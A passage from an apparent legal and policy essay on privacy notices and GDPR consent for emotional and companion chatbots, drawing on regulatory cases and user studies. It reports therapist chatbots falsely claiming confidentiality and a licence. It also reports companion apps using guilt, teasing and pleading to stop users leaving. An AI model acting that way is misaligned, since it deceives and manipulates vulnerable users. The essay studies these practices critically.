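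In *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*, presented in November 2024, Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues at the University of Vaasa in Finland closely read later versions of the same documents (Replika's privacy policy, terms of service and cookies policy) and compared them with press reports, academic work and the Italian authority's findings. Under the privacy policy, Luka still kept data for as long as it needed to fulfil its purposes, with no period given. It used sensitive information from users' messages, though not for marketing, and advised anyone who objected not to provide it, even though Replika encourages people to confide in it.

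One of the researchers also tested the right of access by asking the company for a copy of his data on 28 March. The company forwarded the request to the relevant department on 2 April, but by 10 August he had received nothing. The GDPR allows one month to respond, or three for complex requests.

Even the company's location was in dispute. Its terms placed it in San Francisco. It told the Italian authority, without offering evidence, that it had an establishment in the Netherlands. A reporter for Finland's public broadcaster, whose work the researchers cite, found no sign of a Californian base and followed leads to Moscow.

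Piispanen and colleagues admit that they deliberately chose a notorious case and that their comparison sources were mostly hostile. Their results therefore show how badly a notice can fail, but not how common such failures are among companion apps.

### Chatbots that promise confidentiality

Even a complete privacy notice can leave users misinformed if the chatbot contradicts it. In June 2025 a coalition of consumer and privacy groups asked American regulators to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, platforms where users create characters for others to talk to. Their complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), quotes a conversation with a Character.AI character called "Therapist", which had 46 million interactions. When the tester asked whether private information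 would stay confidential, the chatbot replied that it would keep anything shared with it confidential unless a subpoena or other legal process required disclosure. According to the complaint, both companies' terms let them use chats for many purposes, including product development and marketing.

The groups also tested where such claims come from by creating a character called "Trauma therapist" and stating in its description that it had no licence. In conversation it still claimed to have a North Carolina licence and gave a number. This suggests that the underlying model produces these claims regardless of what the character's creator wrote. A language model continues a conversation with text that fits, and reassurance about confidentiality fits a therapist well. It does not check that text against the company's privacy policy.

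The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes a later, larger test, in which the federation and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, another consumer group, evaluated five therapy chatbots on Character.AI. All five falsely claimed that what users told them was confidential.

The test covered only five characters on one platform, all playing therapists, so it does not show how ChatGPT or Claude would answer. It also does not show how often chatbots make the claim unprompted. But a careful user would ask. A woman who never reads the policy is uninformed, but one who asks her companion directly and believes the answer has been misinformed by the provider's own product. It is hard to see how her consent to any later use could be valid under the GDPR. In the United States, where the FTC acts against deception, the false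 answer may matter more than any gap in the policy.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure that a chatbot discloses it is an AI, but the Article does not require the chatbot to answer questions about who can read the conversation. Providers could have the chatbot answer such questions with a fixed text from the privacy notice.

### Uses that few people expect

Some of the truthful answers would also surprise users, such as the fact that companies measure emotional use. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research that used software to search millions of ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional engagement. That June, Anthropic reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations were "affective", meaning that people sought support, advice or companionship. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional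 attachment to ChatGPT.

To count attached users, software has to judge conversations one at a time, and each judgement is an inference about somebody's feelings. The companies published only totals, and they used software so that staff would not have to read the chats. The research is also useful, since nobody can reduce unhealthy dependence without measuring it. But the policies that King and colleagues read cover this kind of analysis only in general terms. Anthropic, for instance, reserved the right to use aggregated or de-identified data to "study user behavior", and a reader would not guess from those words that software might sort her chats by emotional need.

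Human reviewers also read some conversations. Google and OpenAI warn users not to enter information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. According to King and colleagues, contract workers for Meta told Business Insider that they routinely saw identifying details in the chats they reviewed, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

Detecting a crisis can lead to a police referral. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post about its human reviewers that they may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring self-harm cases at that time, out of respect for users' privacy. This information is public, but someone in distress is unlikely to have read it on a company blog.

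Courts can also obtain conversations. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege that generally keeps what patients tell their psychotherapists out of federal court. No equivalent privilege covers conversations with chatbots, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in a July 2025 interview. He said that the company could have to produce people's most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit. This can happen even when the user is not a party to the lawsuit. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news publishers that were suing it over copyright.

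Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company to name the recipients of users' data, but the regulation's definition of "recipient" leaves out public authorities that obtain data for a particular inquiry under EU or national law. A provider can therefore meet this requirement without telling users that police may demand their chats. If the provider sends chats to the police on its own initiative, the exclusion probably does not apply, and its notice should disclose this.

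### What users believe

In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States who had used general-purpose assistants for emotional support. They asked participants what they thought happened to these conversations.

Some participants believed that HIPAA protected these chats as it protects conversations with a licensed therapist. It normally does not apply, for the reasons given earlier. The researchers also found that people confused the chatbot's apparent empathy with accountability. Therapists have professional duties and can lose their licences, and participants seemed to assume that a chatbot that sounded sympathetic had similar duties.

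The researchers also found what they call "intangible vulnerability", in which people valued their emotional disclosures less than more concrete data, such as financial details or their location, and so felt less need to protect them. This is understandable, since a stolen card number leads to a definite loss, while it is harder to say in advance what someone might lose if a company keeps a record of her worst month. But she can't cancel and replace that record as she could a stolen card.

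Twenty-one interviews are too few to estimate what share of users hold these beliefs, and Europeans, who have no HIPAA, may hold different ones. But the interviews do show a weakness in Article 13's list of required disclosures, which covers only facts about the company. Article 13 doesn't require providers to correct users' assumptions, so a user who thinks medical privacy law protects her could read a complete notice and still misunderstand her position. The notice would also need to tell her that the protections of therapy don't apply.

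### A notice in about 100 words

A better notice would have to be short and appear in the chat itself. *Proactive Privacy Communication Design for Emotional Robots* (Autto, Nuottila and colleagues, 2025) recommends plain language, a suitable tone of voice, visual aids and tailoring to the audience. *Recommendations for Users in the Use of Chatbots with Artificial Intelligence*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), advises users to check whether a chatbot keeps learning from their conversations and to refuse any request for consent that does not define its purpose.

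Suppose the woman in Dublin opens a text-only companion app from an invented Irish company, Mira. Before her first message, she might see this:

> You are chatting with an AI. This is not therapy, and therapists' confidentiality does not apply. Mira Ltd, Dublin, uses your messages to reply (our contract with you) and to detect suicide risk (our legitimate interest in safety). Our staff may read flagged chats. Our US hosting company stores everything for 12 months, and police or courts may obtain it. If you mention your health, may we use that to reply, to remember you, or to train our AI? You can answer yes or no to each, and change your answers later. You can also see, correct, copy or delete your data, object to our use of it, or complain to the Data Protection Commission. The full notice and our contact details are available by tapping here.

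The table checks it against the law.

| Requirement | In the short notice? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1): she is talking to an AI | Yes, though a companion app will probably need reminders too |
| AI Act, Article 50(3): emotion recognition | Not needed for text; a voice mode that detects emotions would need its own sentence |
| Company's identity and contact details | Name only; contacts are one tap away |
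| Purposes and legal grounds | Yes, but see below on suicide risk |
| Recipients | Yes |
| Transfers abroad | Mentions the US; the safeguards are in the full notice |
| Storage period | Yes for chats; safety records and memories may need their own |
| Rights, withdrawal and complaints | Nearly all; the right to restrict use is in the full notice |
| Whether she must provide data; automated decisions | Full notice only |
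| Kinds of inferred data (Article 14) | Partly: it mentions suicide risk but no other labels |

A short notice backed by a full one is acceptable in principle, and European regulators recommend this layered format for online services. The GDPR's list of required disclosures does not include statements about therapy and confidentiality, but the interviews and the tests of therapist characters suggest that users need these statements more than some of the items on the list.

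The part of the notice on suicide risk is the hardest to write. A self-harm score is almost certainly health data, so Mira also needs one of the Article 9 exceptions. The exception for protecting someone's life covers only people who are physically or legally unable to consent, and most users in distress are able to. Mira could ask for explicit consent to the check, but some of the people who refused might be those most at risk. Otherwise it would need a national or EU law that permits such checks in the public interest, with safeguards. Without explicit consent or such a law, an accurate notice to the woman would not make the check lawful.

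## Whether consent is freely given

Mira's notice lets the woman in Dublin refuse each use of her health information. Her consent is freely given only if she could have refused without "detriment" (Recital 42), meaning some disadvantage. Mira would have to prove that refusing would not have left the woman worse off.

### Conditions attached to a service

Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made its service conditional on consent to uses of data that the service does not need. Recital 43 adds a presumption that such consent is not free. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that works only if users agree to location tracking and targeted advertising. Photo editing needs neither, so the consent is invalid. A companion app that refused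 to talk to users unless they allowed training on their messages would be in the same position, since the model can answer a message without later being trained on it.

A company could not show that consent was freely given by pointing to a rival that doesn't train on chats, because the EDPB accepts only a genuinely equivalent service from the same company as an alternative. This makes particular sense for companion chatbots, because a rival's app would not have the character a user may have been talking to for months.

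Article 7(4) does not apply to data that the service needs. Mira cannot reply to a message about antidepressants without processing it, but because the message contains health data, Mira needs explicit consent even to reply. If the user refuses, Mira can't discuss her medication, a loss that follows directly from her refusal.

Memory is a harder case, because a companion works less well if it forgets the user's break-up. In one EDPB example, a lifestyle app asks for motion data that it does not need, then works only to a limited extent once the user withdraws consent. The EDPB calls this detriment and concludes that the consent was never valid. In another, a retailer gives general discounts instead of personalised ones to a shopper who withdraws consent to profiling, and the EDPB sees no detriment. A companion that only stops remembering when the user withdraws consent resembles the retailer,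 but if it also gave shorter or colder replies, it would resemble the lifestyle app.

Companies may also charge people who refuse consent. The EDPB's (2024) opinion on "consent or pay" covers large platforms that offer a choice between targeted advertising and a fee. Under the opinion, the fee must not be so high that it effectively prevents a free choice, and offering a further free version without targeted advertising counts strongly in the company's favour. The opinion might not extend to a small companion app, but its reasoning fits, since someone who confides in a free chatbot because she can't afford a therapist may also be unable to pay for privacy.

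### Unequal power

Recital 43 also rules out consent where there is a clear imbalance between a person and the organisation processing their data, particularly where that organisation is a public authority. The EDPB adds employers, because staff who fear the consequences of refusing can rarely consent freely. Its guidelines allow exceptions. If a film crew comes to an office and the employer gives anyone who does not want to appear an equivalent desk elsewhere, the others can freely consent to being filmed.

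The Court of Justice took a similar view of market power in its 2023 ruling against Meta. A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance weighs against finding that consent was freely given, and users must be able to refuse unnecessary uses of their data without giving up the service.

Few companion apps dominate a market. Their power over a user comes from her attachment to the app, which none of these examples covers. But the EDPB also says consent is invalid if any inappropriate pressure or influence prevents people from exercising their free will. That wording is broad enough to include emotional pressure.

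### The argument from attachment

The case for doubting consent from distressed or attached users has three premises:

1. Consent is free only if refusing is not costly.
2. A distressed or attached user finds refusing costly.
3. The chatbot's warmth draws out the very disclosures that the consent covers.

If all three are true, consent from these users is doubtful even when the notice is perfect.

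The first premise is too strong. A patient with appendicitis may die if she refuses surgery, but this does not make her consent invalid. The danger comes from her illness, which the surgeon did not cause. If the surgeon refused to operate unless she let him sell her scans, her consent to the sale would be in doubt. Consent is in doubt when the person asking for it makes refusal harmful or exploits harm that would already follow from refusal. The EDPB's examples fit this narrower premise.

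There is good evidence that losing an AI companion is painful. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, in which about half of Replika users had romantic relationships with their companions. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted with something like grief. A person who must let her data be used for training or lose her companion is therefore under real pressure to agree. If she can refuse and keep the same companion, her attachment alone does not make refusing hard, unless the companion tries to change her mind.

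### What companions do when users say goodbye

Companion apps try to persuade users to stay when they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. They ran 200 conversations with each app, in which a language model played the user for four exchanges before they sent a goodbye. Two coders judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

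| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%, but an earlier version of the paper gave 43%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. The most common tactic was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed the companion would be hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding them back.

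The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion built for the study and then said goodbye. Those who got a simple farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper describes this as up to 14 times more engagement, which sounds dramatic because the baseline was almost zero, but the extra time was only about 82 seconds.

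The reasons people stayed are more worrying than how long they stayed. Curiosity explained the effect for the teasing reply, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations where the participant kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, although they had first used the software only 15 minutes earlier.

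The researchers paid these participants, who had no prior relationship with the chatbot. The needy reply ("I exist solely for you") worked least well, and guilt had no measurable effect. Both results might differ for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

Participants made no decisions about data, so the experiment bears on consent only by analogy. But if a companion can delay a stranger's exit, it can probably also make an attached user hesitate to refuse consent, especially if the companion is the one asking. The extra messages a user sends before leaving also give the provider more data. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary of the research, reports that curiosity had less effect on people who perceived a manipulative intent. A provider could avoid most of the problem by asking for consent on a plain screen outside the chat,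 in the company's own name.

### Whether warmth draws out disclosure

In 2020, Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could get people to open up by first talking about its own feelings and experiences. They divided 47 people into three groups, who used the chatbot for three weeks, and varied how much it talked about itself in each group. People whose chatbot did so disclosed more deeply in return, and the effect lasted for the whole study. The groups were small, but chance is a less likely explanation for an effect that lasted that long.

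People can disclose more to a chatbot that seems empathetic without believing that it cares about them. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users in the summer of 2025, all of whom had at some point experienced a chatbot as empathetic. Most did not believe that a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them, but almost all said that they disclosed more when it seemed to understand them, and they valued its practical help. One woman talked to a chatbot about her father's death and described how it remembered what she had told it before. Another participant found it easier to open up because the chatbot was a program, so there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of.

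Most of these people did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations. A few assumed that a chatbot designed to be empathetic would also have better data protection. The study interviewed people selected because they had experienced empathy from a chatbot, so it can't show how common any of this is. But it suggests that a reminder that "this is an AI", which the AI Act and several state laws require, will do little to reduce how much people disclose, since these users already knew they were talking to an AI. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that such labels may even deepen users' trust, though his paper is a legal analysis and not an experiment.

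A warm chatbot generally draws people out, but this is weaker evidence of involuntary consent than it seems. Good listeners draw people out too, and we don't usually think a confession to a kind friend is involuntary. Warmth matters more because it can lead people to disclose things they didn't expect to when they consented. A woman who agrees on her first day to let a chatbot remember her conversations may expect to mention her sleep, but three weeks later she has described her marriage. That makes it doubtful whether her consent was informed. Warmth affects whether consent is free mainly when the provider uses it to get users to agree.

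The argument therefore holds where a provider makes the companion conditional on agreement or lets the companion plead for it. It does not show that lonely or attached adults can never consent. Their consent can be free if the request appears on a neutral screen and the companion stays the same whichever answer they choose.

### The comparison with therapy

One objection is that people also consent to therapy when they are distressed, and many become attached to their therapists. If their consent is valid, it seems inconsistent to doubt a chatbot user's.

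Trust is essential to both therapists and conmen, as Krook notes. Therapists, however, have professional duties, including not exploiting a client's dependence, that protect the client even if she consented without thinking. Most chatbot providers owe no comparable duties, so a user's protection depends much more on her consent. Providers also have different incentives. De Freitas and colleagues point out that companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, all of which benefit from longer use.

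The two agreements also cover different things. A client consents to treatment meant to help her, and a therapist who wanted to publish her case would have to ask separately. Training a model on her chats is closer to publishing the case than to treating her. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, someone independent should seek consent when a possible participant depends on the doctor running the study. By the same logic, a companion should not be the one to ask its user for consent to training.

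This reply is limited because providers do have some duties that consent can't remove. Guidelines 05/2020 state that consent does not legitimise fundamentally unfair data collection. Legislators could also add more duties, and Flourish's result suggests that a companion can work without manipulative goodbyes. The contrast between people who owe duties of care and companies that mostly do not could therefore disappear if the law changed.

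Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, calls companion AI a form of non-consensual experimentation on people. Kentucky's attorney general has described Character.AI's product as an "uncontrolled experiment" in a lawsuit, and California's attorney general made a similar allegation against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. No court has accepted the comparison, as far as these accounts show, and users did choose to use the products. The stronger complaint is that nobody told them how little the companies knew about the products' effects.

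### Consent in a crisis

Some users are in a much worse state than the woman with the break-up. The GDPR has no test of an adult's capacity, but medical law does. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. The test is whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and communicate a choice. Someone crying at two in the morning will usually have capacity, but someone in a psychotic episode or on the point of suicide may not. Treating every distressed user as incapable would be wrong, and could shut people out of help they had sought.

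The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation allows researchers in emergencies, under strict conditions, to enrol a patient who is too ill to consent. They must then seek consent without undue delay, and a patient who refuses can object to the use of data already collected. Chatbot providers have less excuse to act before getting consent, because training a model is not urgent.

Suppose the woman had first opened Mira in the middle of a crisis. The app could ask only for the consent it needs to reply, then wait a week before asking about memory and training on a plain screen. It could treat silence as a refusal. The delay would have to be the same for everyone, because identifying distressed users would require the kind of emotional analysis in question.

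Asking for consent later has drawbacks. Consent given next week cannot make this week's processing lawful, because the GDPR requires a legal ground at the time of processing. Reviewing old messages could also be painful. Some people Cao and colleagues interviewed disliked it when chatbots raised sensitive subjects at the wrong moment, so the consent screen should probably show the dates of the messages and let the user decide whether to reread them.

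A second study by Lee's group suggests that people would use such a review. After several weeks with the chatbot, participants could share what they had told it with a mental health professional, and could add to, edit or delete the text first. Some made changes. But they were deciding what one known reader would see, and a decision about training might feel too abstract for people to bother reviewing their text.

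Conversely, if she was calm when she agreed to training in March, her agreement also covers what she writes during a crisis in June. A provider could address this by asking again before training on any conversation that its safety systems have flagged, provided that it had a lawful basis for flagging it.

### Children and parental consent

*What are the rules about an ISS and consent*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), explains that Article 8 of the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children below the national age of consent only if the provider relies on consent. Article 8 therefore does not apply to a company that trains on their data on the basis of legitimate interests, although the company must give particular weight to children's interests. It also does not apply to an app that admits only adults, unless other evidence, such as the app's marketing, suggests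 that it is aimed at children.

The EDPB describes a simple procedure for obtaining parental consent. The service asks the user's age and, if she is too young to consent, asks for a parent's email address and contacts the parent. For riskier uses, it should ask for more proof, such as a one-cent bank transfer from the parent's account. Emotional conversations with a companion surely count as riskier, and a 12-year-old can easily create a second email address to pose as a parent.

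Parental consent is also a particular problem for emotional data because the child may want to talk about the parents. Recital 38 makes an exception to parental consent for preventive or counselling services offered directly to children, and the EDPB gives an online child protection chat as an example. A companion app that sells subscriptions would have difficulty qualifying, though teenagers may still confide in it.

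A parent's consent also stays valid after the child reaches the age at which she can consent for herself, unless she changes or withdraws it. The provider must tell her that she can do so. A mother's consent could therefore still cover what her 16-year-old daughter wrote at 12.

### What age checks can establish

All of these rules depend on knowing who is a child. Users can type a false date of birth. An identity document is better evidence, but it lets the company link the conversations to a name. Software that estimates age from a face is often wrong by a few years, so it can distinguish a child from a 30-year-old far more reliably than a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. None of these methods shows that the adult who approved the account is a parent, or that a teenager old enough to consent felt free to refuse.

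American states are making age checks more important. Under California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law and signed on 10 September 2026, operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives operators a similar choice between removing certain features and establishing that the user is an adult (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*).

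For users under 18, New York bans many of the features that make refusal difficult. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists outputs that imply a relationship with the user, make emotional appeals or flatter the user. A companion that told a 15-year-old "I exist solely for you" would almost certainly break the rule. The outright ban avoids the question of whether a teenager could freely agree to these features.

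In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective and prefers parental controls. The worry about age checks is reasonable, since an adult may have to prove her age before confiding in a chatbot, and the proof could identify her. But parental controls work only if parents know about the chatbot, and many apparently don't. Operators can avoid collecting proof of age by applying children's protections to everyone, which would also spare adults from chatbots that plead with them not to leave.

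## Separate consent for separate uses

Consent must also be specific, so an adult who agrees freely has agreed only to the purpose the provider stated. Article 5 sets out a broader principle, purpose limitation, which applies to all personal data, whatever legal ground a company relies on. A company must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The principle is meant to prevent function creep, the spread of data into uses that nobody mentioned at the start.

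The EDPB's consent guidelines require companies to ask for consent separately for each purpose. If a retailer uses a single request to cover both marketing emails and sharing customers' details with its sister companies, the consent is invalid, because customers cannot accept one and refuse the other. A cable company that has permission to use people's viewing data to recommend programmes must ask again before it lets advertisers use that data.

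A company that relied on another ground, such as its contract with the user, can reuse data more freely, because Article 6(4) allows a new use that is compatible with the original one. It must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect them, and safeguards such as encryption. Using a message about a break-up to fix a fault in the app would probably be compatible, but using it to sell a dating subscription probably would not. Training a model on it falls somewhere in between.

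The EDPB's rule requires separate choices for separate purposes, but not for separate kinds of data. A provider can therefore use a single question to ask for consent to train on all of a user's conversations, even if she would share those about recipes but not those about her break-up.

### The uses of one conversation

When the woman in Dublin writes about her break-up, she wants an answer. The provider can also use her message to remember her situation, check whether she is at risk, train a model or choose advertisements, and it can have staff read the message or pass it to another company. Memory may help her the next day, and she can see it working. A safety check may protect her even if she would not have asked for it. Training mostly benefits the company and its future users, while advertising uses her circumstances to sell her something.

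Human review and transfer are hard to place in the legal scheme because they are means rather than purposes. Staff may read a chat to judge a suicide risk or to grade a reply, and an outside company may receive it to store it or to target advertisements. A provider could describe human review as part of improving its service and ask for a single consent to both. But a user who accepts automated training might still object to a stranger reading about her marriage. It would be better to ask about review separately, even though the GDPR doesn't clearly require it.

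King and colleagues consider purpose limitation underdeveloped for language models. They give the example of people who shared ChatGPT conversations by link and ticked a box to make them discoverable. Search engines could then index the conversations, and some users apparently did not realise that anyone could find them. OpenAI removed the feature after public criticism.

### When conversations moved to a new use

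South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission decided one of the clearest cases in April 2021. Users of two Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, uploaded their chat histories from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and the apps estimated how much affection the messages showed. Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to develop Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Iruda chose its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties. Scatter Lab launched Iruda in December 2020 and suspended it within about three weeks, after users complained that its replies were offensive or appeared to contain personal details.

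Scatter Lab's privacy policy mentioned developing new services, and the company treated logging in as agreement to the policy. The Commission held that this wording did not let people who wanted dating advice foresee that the company would build a chatbot from their messages. It also found that Scatter Lab had used information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and data about children under 14 without parental consent. The penalties totaled 103.3 million won, about $90,000. Each conversation also included a second person, who may never have opened the app and so may never have agreed to its policy. Chatbot users create a smaller version of the same problem when they describe a former partner.

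Scatter Lab reused the messages itself, whereas BetterHelp sent information to other companies. According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp gave Facebook the email addresses of more than seven million users and visitors so that it could advertise to them and to people like them. Facebook matched over four million of them to accounts. An email address is ordinary data, but because this list came from a counselling service, it showed that everyone on it had at least considered therapy.

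The FTC's 2023 order requires BetterHelp to get express consent before disclosing personal information to certain third parties, but bans the company outright from sharing health information for advertising. The FTC therefore did not treat a clearer request for consent as enough to make that use acceptable.

Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI concerns the use of people's chats with a model to improve that model. These two uses are more closely related than those in Iruda's case, since users were at least writing to a chatbot. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the state's attorney general alleges that the company acted unfairly or deceptively by "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune, or further train, its language model, and that it concealed important facts about its use of children's data.

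The word "retroactively" matters most here because people can hold back if a company tells them about training before they write. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, which had changed its privacy policy and then rented out information it had collected under the old one.

OpenAI changed how it separated health conversations from other chats within about six months, without a regulator or lawsuit forcing it to. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company opened a separate space for health conversations in January, with its own memories and no training on what people wrote there. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the July version, which let US users connect medical records and use them in any chat. OpenAI promised not to train on conversations that used those records, regardless of the user's training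 setting.

By 19 November the promise was narrower. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) keeps connected records out of training but allows training on conversations that refer to them, "depending on your ChatGPT settings". A conversation in which ChatGPT explains someone's prescription for antidepressants reveals much of what the record does. Because the training setting is on by default, a user who relied on the July promise and never changed the setting has lost that protection. The notice does not address conversations that people had while the earlier promise was in effect.

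In the United States, each company sets its own rules for the health data people give it. Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, described this underlying problem in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

### What providers offer

When Anthropic asked existing users to decide about training in 2025, its prompt showed a prominent "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller training switch that was already turned on. Users could turn it off there or later in settings. The choice covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes, so adding one line to last year's conversation about a break-up can bring that conversation into training. Anthropic excludes incognito chats and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, but it does not offer to exclude emotional conversations as a group.

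Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements. This list closely follows the GDPR's special categories, although the change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta notified users of the change but gave them no way to opt out, apart from not using the AI or adjusting their general advertising preferences.

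OpenAI came to advertising later. *From chatbots to adbots* (2024), by the campaign group Privacy International, noted that OpenAI had said it was not currently interested in putting ads in ChatGPT, and advised readers to be sceptical. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. It shows them only to adults on the Free and Go plans, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. Free users can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer messages and features. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, not conversations.

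OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. This rule covers where ads appear, so it is narrower than Meta's rule on which topics may inform them. With personalisation on, OpenAI may use past chats and memory to choose ads, and its help page makes no explicit exception for emotional chats. A woman who wrote about loneliness on Monday might see an ad that reflects it while planning a dinner on Friday. She can turn off personalisation, but ads will still reflect the current chat. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes the exclusion as part of a test that OpenAI will "expand responsibly", so the rule may change.

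The table lists the main choices. The ChatGPT entries come mostly from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and its advertising page, and *How to turn off ChatGPT memory* in Popular Science gives the default for memory. The entries for Meta AI and Replika are based on older statements, so those settings may have changed.

| Service and date | Training | Memory | Advertising | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
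| **ChatGPT** (October–November 2026) | On by default for personal accounts; separate control for voice | On by default; own switch | Free and Go plans only; personalisation has its own switch | No switch of its own |
| **Claude** (2025–26) | User must choose; switch preset to on in the 2025 prompt | Optional; own switch | None; Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads | No switch of its own; staff may read flagged chats and feedback |
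| **Gemini** (2026) | On by default for adults, through Keep Activity | Own setting; Google relies on consent in Europe | Google said in January that it had no plans for ads in the app | On by default; turning off Keep Activity stops review for product improvement only |
| **Meta AI** (2025) | On by default | On; users can delete individual memories | On outside the excluded regions; no opt-out; listed topics excluded | Contract workers read some chats |
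| **Replika** (2023–24) | Chat snippets and ratings improve the model; no separate choice | Part of the product | Luka said it did not use sensitive information from messages for marketing | No separate choice |

Opting out of training may not cover every conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out can still send the company an entire conversation by giving one reply a thumbs up. Someone who does this because an answer about her grief was kind may allow OpenAI to train on everything she wrote before it. Under the GDPR, it would be hard to call that thumbs up specific consent to training.

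### Allowing everything except emotional data

No service in the table lets a person refuse only the uses of her conversations that involve her emotions. Their settings separate data by use and sometimes by source, such as voice or connected records. The companies exclude some subjects from some uses, but they decide which conversations belong to those subjects, and users normally can't see how their conversations were classified. Loneliness, jealousy and grief do not clearly belong under "health", so a company could follow a rule excluding health conversations and still use conversations about these feelings.

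ChatGPT's memory comes closest, because users can remove individual items. The woman could delete the entry about her break-up or select "Don't mention this again", though the second option leaves the original chat in place. Either way, she can act only after ChatGPT has stored the item and she has found it. According to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health, unless users explicitly asked. OpenAI now warns on its memory page that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

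Remembering such details can help users. Axios described a user who asked ChatGPT about vaccinations for a trip. Based on laboratory results the user had uploaded earlier, ChatGPT suggested one that a nurse had missed, and the nurse agreed. Likewise, a companion chatbot that forgot every sad conversation would be less useful to someone who wanted support over several weeks. She might want it to remember her emotional data but not want that data used for training or advertising, so a single "exclude emotional data" switch for all uses would be too crude.

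### The detection problem

To exclude emotional conversations, a provider must first identify them, which normally means checking every conversation for feelings. A user who opts out of emotional analysis is therefore, in effect, asking the company to analyse all her messages for emotion. The same difficulty arises outside the companies. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella had GPT-5 label each ChatGPT memory to find those containing sensitive information such as health data.

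Providers already do some of this. OpenAI has to recognise a conversation about mental health to keep ads out of it. It also uses the general topics users discuss to help estimate whether they are under 18. But its safety summaries cover only acute risks of suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and a filter that caught ordinary sadness would have to label far more people.

A filter that excludes emotional conversations would also make mistakes. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of emotional conversations and 95% of all others, and that 2.9% of conversations are emotional, the share Anthropic reported for "affective" chats in 2025. Out of a million conversations, 29,000 would be emotional, and the filter would catch 27,550 of them and miss 1,450. It would also exclude 48,550 that were not emotional, nearly two-thirds of everything it removed.

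Wrongly excluding chats from training does little harm, since the company loses only some text about recipes. The 1,450 missed conversations matter more because their writers believe the company has left them out. A provider could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but it would also discard more ordinary chats. If the company stores the labels, the wrongly excluded chats become more worrying, since tens of thousands of people would have a false record of distress attached to their accounts.

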